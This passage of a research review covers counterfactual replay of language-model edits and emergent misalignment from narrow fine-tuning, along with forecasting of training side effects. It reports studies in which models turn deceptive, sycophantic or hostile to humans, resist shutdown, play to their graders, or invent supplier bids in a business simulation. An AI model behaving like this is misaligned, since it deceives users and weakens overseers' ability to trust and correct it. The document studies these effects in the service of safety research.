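Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to compare several ways of changing a model. Besides the Louvre edit, they used MEMIT to make GPT2-XL place koalas in New Zealand. They also tested steering towards truthful answers, steering from male towards female biographies, and instruction tuning. For each change, they replayed 500 Wikipedia continuations of up to 25 tokens.

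MEMIT had the lowest edit distance of any method, at 10 to 15%. However, the researchers couldn't get MEMIT to make successful edits on Llama 3, which they used to test instruction tuning, so the differences between methods may partly be due to differences between models.

Edit distance also gives little information about the kind of change. In one continuation, the original Llama 3 described Ahmed Hosny as an Egyptian weightlifter, and the instruction-tuned version described him as a squash player. In another, the original confused conchiolins with the buttons of the peyote cactus, while the tuned version described them as proteins in eggshell. A single altered word near the start can also produce a large edit distance.

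Only 54.6% of the Louvre replays named Rome, far below MEMIT's scores on the usual tests. Part of this gap probably arises because Ravfogel and colleagues chose sentences in which the original model had written "Paris", and the noise used to sample those sentences tends to favour "Paris". In the two-token example, the edited model writes "Rome" in 73% of fresh samples but in only 63% of replays that began as "Paris". The 54.6% figure is therefore the share of these particular sentences that the edit would have changed. Fresh samples from the edited model would probably mention Rome more often.

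The koala sentences show that an edit can change the targeted fact without changing related knowledge. In one replay, the edited model generated text saying that koalas live only in New Zealand and that one of the best places to find them there is Uluru, which is in Australia.

Replay needs the edited model's logits, so it can show an edit's side effects in more detail but can't forecast them before the edit is made.

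### Why the answer is not unique

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 30% of the time, and after a change it answers "yes" 40% of the time. Suppose also that it picks its answer by rolling a ten-sided die, and that the original model answers "yes" on rolls of 1 to 3. If the changed model answers "yes" on 1 to 4, every old "yes" would have stayed a "yes". If it answers "yes" on 4 to 7, every old "yes" would have been a "no". Both versions fit the probabilities, and no amount of sampling can tell them apart. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a general form of this example. With more possible answers, there are even more ways to map old answers to new ones, and *TACC* (2026) notes that infinitely many joint distributions share the same factual and counterfactual probabilities.

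Some of the possible mechanisms seem plainly wrong. A common way to sample is to lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and pick the one where a random number falls. Oberst and Sontag show that the counterfactual then depends on the order of the options. Their example has four, which could be cities:

| City | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
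| Lyon | 0.25 | 0 |
| Paris | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rome | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Milan | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose the original answer was Paris, so the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, Lyon is gone and Paris moves to the start of the line. The same random number now falls on whichever city comes next in the order, Rome or Milan. A switch from Paris to Rome is odd, because the change made Rome less likely and left Paris as likely as before.

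Oberst and Sontag rule out such results with a condition they call counterfactual stability. An outcome can switch to an alternative only if the change multiplied the alternative's probability by a larger factor than the original outcome's. Gumbel-max always meets this condition. If Paris had the largest sum before the change, Milan can overtake it only if Milan's logit rises relative to Paris's. In the example, Paris would stay Paris about 77% of the time and become Milan the rest of the time, but could never become Rome.

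Stability doesn't single out Gumbel-max, however, because other mechanisms satisfy it too. Lorberbom et al. (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, propose a family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max, and train one to minimize the variance of the estimated treatment effect.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with an older theory of human choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people give each option a fixed value plus a random fluctuation and choose the highest total. If a language model samples this way from more than two tokens, with independent fluctuations that follow the same distribution for every token, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. The mathematics is sound, but nothing shows that a language model does sample this way. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the argument as mainly an appeal to precedent.

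The choice of mechanism affects how large the side effects look. In the four-city example, the two models disagree in about 40% of draws under Gumbel-max, but a mechanism designed to make them agree more often could reduce this to 30% without changing either model's probabilities. The 10 to 15% for MEMIT therefore depends on both the edit and the noise model.

### Should the noise stay fixed at all?

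Beckers argues that this approach starts from a doubtful picture of a language model, because developers intend the sampling to be truly random. If it is, there is no hidden noise to carry over, and the original answer gives no information about what the model would have written in other circumstances. We can find out what it would have replied to a different prompt by running the model on that prompt now. This also works for commercial models, whose logits users can't see.

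On this view, the Gumbel method shows only what the output might have been if the prompt had been different and the output had stayed close to the original. That closeness is useful for some purposes. But people trying to explain an answer often look for a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different answer, and a method biased towards similar answers makes such changes harder to find.

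Computers generate random numbers by a fixed procedure, so the same numbers could be reused with the changed model. But this would mean modelling the actual sampler, which often lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and picks the token where the random number falls. The counterfactual would then depend on the order of the tokens in the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with what the model has learned.

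Beckers discusses changed prompts and leaves changed weights to later work. Shared noise is useful for measuring the side effects of an edit, whether or not it shows what would really have happened, because it removes differences that have nothing to do with the edit. Beckers accepts this kind of use and cites work in which shared noise reduces the number of samples needed to compare models. But its usefulness for comparison is no reason to believe that a particular sentence really would have named Pope Hadrian as the founder of the Louvre.

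### Counterfactuals over meanings

Keeping the noise for each token fixed can also preserve the choice of token rather than its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model playing an adventure game. The model meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. Token-level replay makes "2" more likely because the model chose that token before, but a sensible counterfactual would make a cautious choice more likely.

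Something similar can happen in ordinary text, because the recovered noise is tied to a position, such as the twelfth token. If the new text gains or loses a word, noise that favoured a noun may be applied where the sentence needs a verb.

Pona and colleagues therefore sort outputs into categories of meaning, such as cautious and courageous. They infer the noise that produced the original output's category, use that noise to find the category in the new situation, and then favour outputs in that category. A person can choose the categories, or a second language model can propose them. The method needs only samples from the model, but it needs many.

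They tested this on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, which they steered from male towards female subjects. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with their method. The texts still used female pronouns about as often, so the method hadn't undone the steering.

Pona and colleagues chose to have their method keep profession the same, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the steering had fewer side effects. Keeping profession fixed is useful for someone who wants a version of a biography that differs only in gender, but it could hide the effect from an auditor who wants to know whether steering pushes women into different jobs.

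### Replaying an agent's episode

An agent's results depend on its surroundings as well as its own text, so replaying an episode requires reproducing the randomness in both. Oberst and Sontag developed their method for such cases. They replayed simulated sepsis treatments under a different policy to find the patients for whom it would have made the most difference. Doctors could then review those cases instead of relying on an average, which can make a dangerous policy look good.

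*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies the idea to a language model that configures a 5G mobile network. An operator might ask for a test with eight users and a certain rule for sharing capacity among them, then read the model's report and wonder what would have happened under another rule. The agent, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, had stored its token noise. The mobile network's randomness, such as fluctuations in traffic, was unknown, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it from the agent's actions and the measured speeds and delays. They then replayed the agent with the new instruction and ran its new actions through a simulator.

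The "real" network in these tests was itself a more detailed simulation, so the researchers could rerun it with the same random seed to get the correct answer. In 100 cases, an LLM judge compared the correct report with reports from the replay, a fresh run on the real network and a fresh run on the simulator. It chose the replay as the closest match in 92 cases and the fresh run on the real network in the other 8. The replay's average error in predicted data speeds was also about half that of the fresh run on the real network.

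These results are good evidence that the method recovers the network's conditions. They don't test whether Gumbel-max is the right mechanism, because the correct answers also came from a rerun with shared randomness.

A single replay can still be wrong, so Farzaneh and colleagues also produce sets of reports. They draw several estimates of the network's noise, keep reports that score well and differ from those already in the set, and stop once the best is good enough. They set the thresholds using 150 episodes with known answers. This guarantees, with high confidence, that the share of sets without an acceptable report stays below a limit the operator chooses. The guarantee holds on average for episodes like those 150, and may fail for a very different network or set of instructions.

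### Adjusting how close the new text stays

Recovered noise can also serve as a control. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, wanted to show students an improved version of their own writing instead of a model essay by someone else. They recover the noise that would have led a language model to produce the student's text, then replay it under a prompt that asks for a higher score on one criterion:

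next token = the token with the largest (logit + β × recovered noise)

A larger β keeps the result closer to the original. In the two-token example, with noise of 1.8 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Rome", the edited model's answer stays "Paris" when β is 1. When β is 0.5, the sums are 1.9 for "Paris" and 2.05 for "Rome", so the answer becomes "Rome".

With β below 1, the result is no longer strictly a counterfactual. Shrinking the noise has the same effect as enlarging the logits, so the model picks its most likely tokens more often than it normally would. McNichols and colleagues used β values of only 0.1 and 0.05.

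The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 on summaries by school students. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Validity measures how well an LLM judge's scores agree with the intended scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training of the model | Recovered noise | Similarity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| None | Yes | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Student writing | No | 0.38 | 0.15 |
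| Student writing | Yes | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| Student writing and score comparisons | No | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Student writing and score comparisons | Yes | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The noise made the texts more similar in every case, but meeting the intended score required training on pairs of texts with different scores. After training on student writing alone, the noise kept the model's output so close to the original that the requested score had almost no effect.

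Four people with English teaching experience compared these rewrites with ones from a prompt that asked for minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the noise-based version closer to the student's text 62% of the time. They found the two kinds about equally useful overall. McNichols and colleagues caution that the recovered noise describes a language model imitating the student, because students plan and revise rather than sampling tokens from left to right.

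### Counterfactual images

With images, the usual question is how a picture would have looked if one attribute had been different, such as whether a person wears glasses. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) set out an early method for answering it and applied the method to medical images. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with diffusion models. Its sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so each starting noise leads to one image. Running the sampler backwards from a finished picture approximately recovers the starting noise. The sampler then runs forwards from this noise with the new attribute.

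Researchers judge the results by three tests. Composition means that the picture comes back the same when nothing is changed. Reversibility means that making a change and then undoing it returns the original. Effectiveness means that a separate classifier detects the new attribute. Gumbel-max replay passes the composition test exactly, and the 54.6% for the Louvre measures effectiveness.

None of these tests is enough on its own. On images of handwritten digits, an earlier method named DiffSCM had the lowest reversibility error of the methods compared because it often failed to change the images. The classifier recognised the requested digit in only 17% of its pictures.

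A developer can make a change more effective by strengthening guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the requested attributes. But the backward run that recovers the noise uses no guidance, so the forward run no longer reverses it and the picture drifts from the original. Rasal and colleagues reduce this drift with semantic abduction, in which a second network summarises the original picture and the generator receives the summary at every step. The table shows their results for adding or removing glasses in photographs of faces. Effectiveness is out of 100, and lower is better in the other columns.

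| Method | Guidance | Effectiveness | Composition error | Reversibility error | Change in identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | None | 94.1 | 0.034 | 0.084 | 0.119 |
| Noise only | 2 | 99.1 | 0.130 | 0.211 | 0.171 |
| Noise only | 3 | 99.3 | 0.196 | 0.297 | 0.197 |
| Noise and summary | None | 93.3 | 0.007 | 0.048 | 0.077 |
| Noise and summary | 2 | 96.9 | 0.130 | 0.185 | 0.096 |
| Noise and summary | 3 | 97.7 | 0.174 | 0.222 | 0.107 |

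Using the summary made the glasses edit slightly less reliable but kept the person more recognisable. Adjusting the guidance at each step to keep the forward run closer to the backward one also helped preserve backgrounds and hairstyles.

Here too, several summaries can fit the same picture and lead to different counterfactuals. Correlations in the training photographs cause further errors. In early experiments, adding a smile sometimes removed the person's hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues reduced these errors by also giving the generator information on whether the person was male, bald, or wearing lipstick or a hat, and holding those attributes fixed.

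## Why does narrow training change unrelated behaviour?

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on subjects absent from the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model. They disagree about why it happens, and no single explanation fits every result. The evidence suggests that training strengthens tendencies the model already had, and that the effect is strongest on prompts resembling the training data.

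### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity. Most of its answers were still normal, with misaligned answers making up 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

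Betley and colleagues also trained several comparison models. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone was not the cause. In another version, the assistant wrote the same insecure code for users who said they needed it for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A model trained to comply with harmful requests complied more often but was much less misaligned on ordinary questions, so the insecure code had done more than weaken the model's refusals.

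Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning of any kind, which can erode a model's earlier safety training.

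Similar effects occur without any harmful data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

### A character the model already represents

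One explanation is that the training selects a character for the model to imitate. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of author, and an author's traits tend to go together. Someone who knowingly hands over unsafe code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the insecure answers are evidence that the speaker is malicious. When the code is for a security course, the speaker has an innocent reason to write it. The bird names fit this explanation well, since they are typical of nineteenth-century authors.

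In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model wrote an answer, then processed it twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since only the prompt changed, any difference in the residual stream came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream and called the space they span a persona subspace.

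The persona subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.80), probably because formal language looks much the same in medicine and in code. But about 82% of the overlap between the persona subspaces lay outside the style directions.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from the residual stream at every step:

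h' = h − UUᵀh

Here h is the activation, and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. If the subspace were the single direction (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) would become (0, 4). In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model without fine-tuning it. An LLM judge counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

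| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added strongly | 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random vector of equal length added | 0% |

These results are good evidence that the persona subspace can cause broad misalignment, but weaker evidence about how that misalignment normally arises. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice (its score for doing so fell from 0.90 to 0), so the removal may have prevented the model from portraying any bad character, rather than preventing a narrow lesson from spreading. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but Nadaf did not check that it carried as much of the model's activity. Removing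 the persona subspace only after training, while the model ran, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

Nadaf also repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code written for a security course. The character explanation predicts less misalignment from the course version, but the course models gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for the insecure-code models. At the first training step, insecure code did push the model further towards misaligned answers, as predicted, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets produced. Training on ordinary friendly conversations produced a slightly larger push than insecure code did. Nadaf concludes that the implied intent has a small effect on top of a broad drift that any fine-tuning causes.

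If bad answers are evidence about the speaker, bad answers on several subjects should be stronger evidence than the same number on one. Nadaf compared training on bad data from one subject with training on the same amount spread across four. The mixture gave 26.9% misaligned answers and single subjects averaged 15.4%, but this difference could be due to chance. A harmless mixture of the same size and variety gave 1.0%. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of prewritten answers, showed a small extra effect from mixing subjects.

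### Generalisation to similar prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a model generalises from harmful examples much as it does from any others, with the largest changes on prompts similar to the training data. They measured similarity in the original model's activations:

distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where h is the activation for a test prompt and μ is the average activation for the training prompts. They used 822 real user prompts that a malicious assistant could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and twelve combinations of model and training data. After fine-tuning, an LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was.

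Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evil scores was −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before. The researchers averaged the scores in bins of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation is weaker evidence about single prompts. They also report the layer with the best correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers. For the three advice datasets, the prompts closer to the training data were more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where it was not as strongly linked to distance.

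The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code format. Most test questions for emergent misalignment resemble requests for advice more than requests for code, so the similarity explanation predicts this difference.

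The same paper tested whether all misaligned models share one direction in their activations. In an Olmo model with 32 billion weights, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

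This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding that three misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction. But those models had learned from medical, financial and sports advice, which all share a format. Nadaf's persona subspaces did include code, but Nadaf derived them from prompts describing the speaker, whereas Li and colleagues compared models after training. Descriptions of a reckless speaker could have much in common across subjects even if training on different subjects changes the model in different ways.

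Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil in a system prompt. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less evil further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 on an unfiltered set of prompts. For the prompted models, the correlation averaged −0.08 and varied widely between models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona.

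That conclusion is right if the persona is supposed to appear equally in every answer, but a persona could be involved and still appear mainly in contexts like the training data. In Nadaf's ordinary fine-tuned model, the share of misaligned answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others, yet removing one small subspace during training eliminated all the misalignment. The bird-name result is also hard to explain by subject matter alone, since a question about inventions has little to do with birds. A model might still represent a question about inventions as similar to one about bird names, perhaps because both are short requests for a fact.

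Fine-tuning may change a model's answers to some questions more easily than others. Zhang and colleagues measured each test prompt's activations along 150 directions before fine-tuning, then fitted a formula that used these measurements to predict the fine-tuned model's score on that prompt. The formula explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores on prompts left out of the fitting. Scores also correlated at about 0.3 with those of the model before assistant training, which suggests that fine-tuning partly restores older behaviour. The training data still mattered, since both relationships left much of the variation unexplained and different datasets produced different patterns of misalignment. Both findings about activations can also be used to forecast side effects, as the next section describes.

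### A broad solution that is easier to learn

Suppose every training example contains bad medical advice. A model could fit the examples by giving bad advice on everything or only on medicine. The data doesn't penalise the broad solution, just as documents labelled false don't penalise a model for believing them. The narrow solution also requires the model to limit its bad advice to medicine.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained the narrow solution by penalising changes in the model's answers on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the bad advice with a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one, and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the weights. Ordinary training tends to find solutions with these properties.

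Zhang and colleagues changed how the learning rate rose and fell during training, looking for a run that learned risky financial advice at least as well as another but stayed better aligned on other questions. They found no meaningful difference, and the apparent gaps shrank as they collected more answers. In most of their experiments with various models and datasets, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data better. The learning-rate experiments covered only one model and one dataset, so a different method might succeed.

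This explanation doesn't rule out the others, because it leaves open why the broad solution is easier. A persona subspace that already influences many subjects could be the reason, and similarity could then determine where the change shows most. Domingues and colleagues point out that the support for each explanation comes from different models, data and training settings, so existing studies aren't enough to choose between them.

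### Different kinds of misalignment

Most studies report only the share of answers that a judge considers misaligned. Domingues and colleagues instead developed a benchmark named EMERGE, which measures eight behaviours with 3,202 test items and leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

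If a model deceives in 60% of answers before training and 80% afterwards, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has risen by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
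| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

If narrow training gave a model a single evil character, all these behaviours should become more common together. They did in Ministral, but Gemma-4 became much more deceptive and otherwise hardly changed. Deception was already common in the original models, so a modest increase in its rate gives a large shift. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8 may have avoided these changes because LoRA left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

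The usual eight questions from the insecure-code experiment indicated fairly well how much a model had changed overall, but not how it had changed. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, averaged over the eight models, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. These differences count against a single all-purpose evil character, but they are compatible with several characters that have different faults. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

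### Business training and honesty in Claude

Side effects like these also occur in commercial models. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

The change reduced Opus 4.8's earnings in Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Opus 4.8 did not show its predecessor's misaligned behaviour there, but it negotiated worse deals and fell for more scams. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the removal also made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, or malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. On one measure he cites, the rate rose from 0.07% for Opus 4.7 to 0.26% for Opus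 4.8. The timing is consistent with this, but Anthropic did not attribute the increase to the removed training.

The missing training may not explain all the lost income either. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' own account, reports that the model did much better when it reasoned less, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens. Andon Labs suggests that this filled its memory sooner, so it had to summarise and forget more often.

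We also cannot attribute all of Opus 4.8's greater honesty to removing the business training. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code go unmentioned, but the two versions differed in other ways. The business training was also closer to the dishonesty than insecure code is to praise of dictators, since a model that practises negotiation may learn to bluff. Similarity therefore seems enough to explain the dishonesty, without assuming that the model's character changed.

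Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest. Later results suggest this is difficult. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers.

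### Pleasing the grader in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change a general tendency as well as specific skills, as an experiment with the OpenAI model o3 shows. OpenAI took versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. It made two copies of each version and gave them synthetic documents about a grader and an opposing authority. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the authority preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure was

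grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the authority prefers it

A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, so the model increasingly followed the grader, even on neutral matters of style. Because the two copies differed only in who preferred which style, this comparison isolates the tendency to please the grader.

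## Can the side effects of training data be predicted before training?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 before learning that business training had made the model less honest. A reliable forecast would have let the company change the data before training. Developers can often predict better than chance which behaviours a dataset will affect, but not how large the effects will be. Forecasts are weakest for data that looks harmless, and some correct forecasts describe changes that almost any training would have caused.

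### Reading the data

The simplest way to predict side effects is to have a person or a language model read the dataset and guess. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this on over 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a kind of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, and asks how likely training is to make that misbehaviour more common. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned each named model on its dataset and gave it 200 multiple-choice questions on each misbehaviour. They counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless data caused in the same model.

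Each forecaster's score is its AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that saw 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.448, but they were weaker models than the other forecasters.

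Chen and colleagues got a better result by splitting the task. A language model first searches the dataset and reports its flaws, and a reader then rates how coherently the data encourages each kind of misbehaviour. To predict a given misbehaviour, a simple statistical formula fitted to earlier training runs combines four numbers: the rating for that misbehaviour, the highest rating for any misbehaviour, how often that misbehaviour increased in earlier runs, and how often the model shows it before training. This forecaster scored 0.801 on new datasets and on models more capable than those in the earlier runs. It relied mostly on the highest rating for any misbehaviour, which makes sense if narrow bad data can cause broad misalignment.

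The fitted formula's advantage was larger for the probabilities than for the ranking. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula (0.785), but the average squared error of its probabilities was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would have given an error of about 0.17.

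Removing the training examples that the forecaster flagged from 1,000 ordinary conversations reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice tests in most cases. But it worked better than removing the same number of examples at random only in some cases, and in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 the benefit was within the margin of error.

The side effects of training a model to show ordinary character traits are also hard to predict by reading. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show 24 traits, one at a time, and measured how the other traits changed. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help harm someone, and training it to claim sentience made it more concerned with self-preservation. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the changes after reading the definitions and test questions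 for all the traits. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the results, compared with 0.24 when the models predicted their own changes.

### Datasets selected for surprise

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test a theory of when they occur. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for more. Their work at the research organisation Transluce uses three criteria:

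- **Elicitation.** Training on the dataset must make the model show a chosen behaviour more often. An LLM judge scores the trained model's answers, and the average has to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model.
- **Naturalness.** The dataset should read like ordinary training data for an assistant. A judge repeatedly chooses the more natural of two datasets, and the results give each one a rating, as in chess.
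- **Surprise.** A reader should not expect the behaviour. Three GPT-5.6 models read the data and choose from a list of eight behaviours, and the surprise score is the share of them that miss the intended one.

The eight behaviours include encouraging self-harm, resisting shutdown, becoming distressed under criticism, and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Some of the search programs gradually improved written descriptions of datasets or trained a model to rewrite ordinary examples, while others filtered or rewrote existing data. The programs tested datasets of about 150 examples each on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Stronger judges not used in the search then re-scored 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 still produced the intended behaviour.

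Ye and colleagues did not filter these datasets by naturalness or surprise score, so many are easy to predict. All three GPT-5.6 models failed to predict the behaviour for 20% of them. One such dataset contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when a user criticised it.

To compare people with language models, Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets, eight for each behaviour. Each researcher read a few datasets and chose from the same eight behaviours. Four failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions from 21 people. Ye and colleagues later found that many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so they counted any of these as correct. The table also shows the results under their original rule, which accepted only the behaviour the search had targeted.

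| Answers counted as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The more generous rule inflates the 86%. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown". Since 67% of the datasets caused that behaviour, someone who always gave that answer would have been right slightly more often than the researchers. But the model also did much better than the researchers under the original rule, so its lead doesn't depend on this one answer.

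Both scores depend on how the datasets were selected. The search favoured datasets whose effects language models failed to predict, and the 64 in the test covered a range of surprise scores. The researchers scored 24 percentage points above chance on the least surprising datasets but only 5 above on the most surprising, so a different mixture would have given a different average. The selection affects GPT-5.6 Sol's score more directly, because its own mistakes helped to define which datasets counted as surprising. It would almost certainly have scored much lower on a test of only the datasets that all three GPT-5.6 models had missed. Selecting datasets this way puts the model at a disadvantage relative to people, which makes its lead more convincing.

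Selecting for surprising effects may also favour flukes, because nobody can predict an effect that came from chance. Some datasets did not produce their side effect again when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. Surprising effects were also less likely to appear in other models. Of the datasets whose effect all three GPT-5.6 models predicted, 84% produced it in all five other models tested, compared with 53% of those whose effect all three missed.

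The 63% and 86% therefore don't measure how often someone reading ordinary training data would foresee a problem. The data in the test was unusually misleading, but the question was easier than the one a developer faces, because the readers knew that each dataset caused at least one of eight listed behaviours. The easier question probably also explains why language models did so much better here than in *Alignment Forecasting*, where they had to judge whether a particular misbehaviour would increase at all.

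### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training data can sometimes give a model a trait that a reader could not recognise in the data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait writes data unrelated to the trait, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on this data can acquire the trait.

One of the methods that Transluce adapted, logit-linear selection, shows how ordinary text can transmit a preference. The program starts with a standard dataset and gives each answer y to a prompt x the score

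score = log p(y | x, with an instruction to have the trait) − log p(y | x)

An answer scores highly if the instruction makes the model more likely to write it, even if the answer never mentions the trait. This increase may be tiny for one answer, but training on many high-scoring answers can have a large effect. Someone reading the answers can't see the probabilities that connect them to the trait.

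The effect can also reach a different kind of input. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), student models trained on number sequences generated by teacher models with various traits. The students' internal representations of images moved towards their teacher's trait by 5.44% on average. Students of a teacher without a trait moved by −0.08%, so training on numbers alone did not cause the shift.

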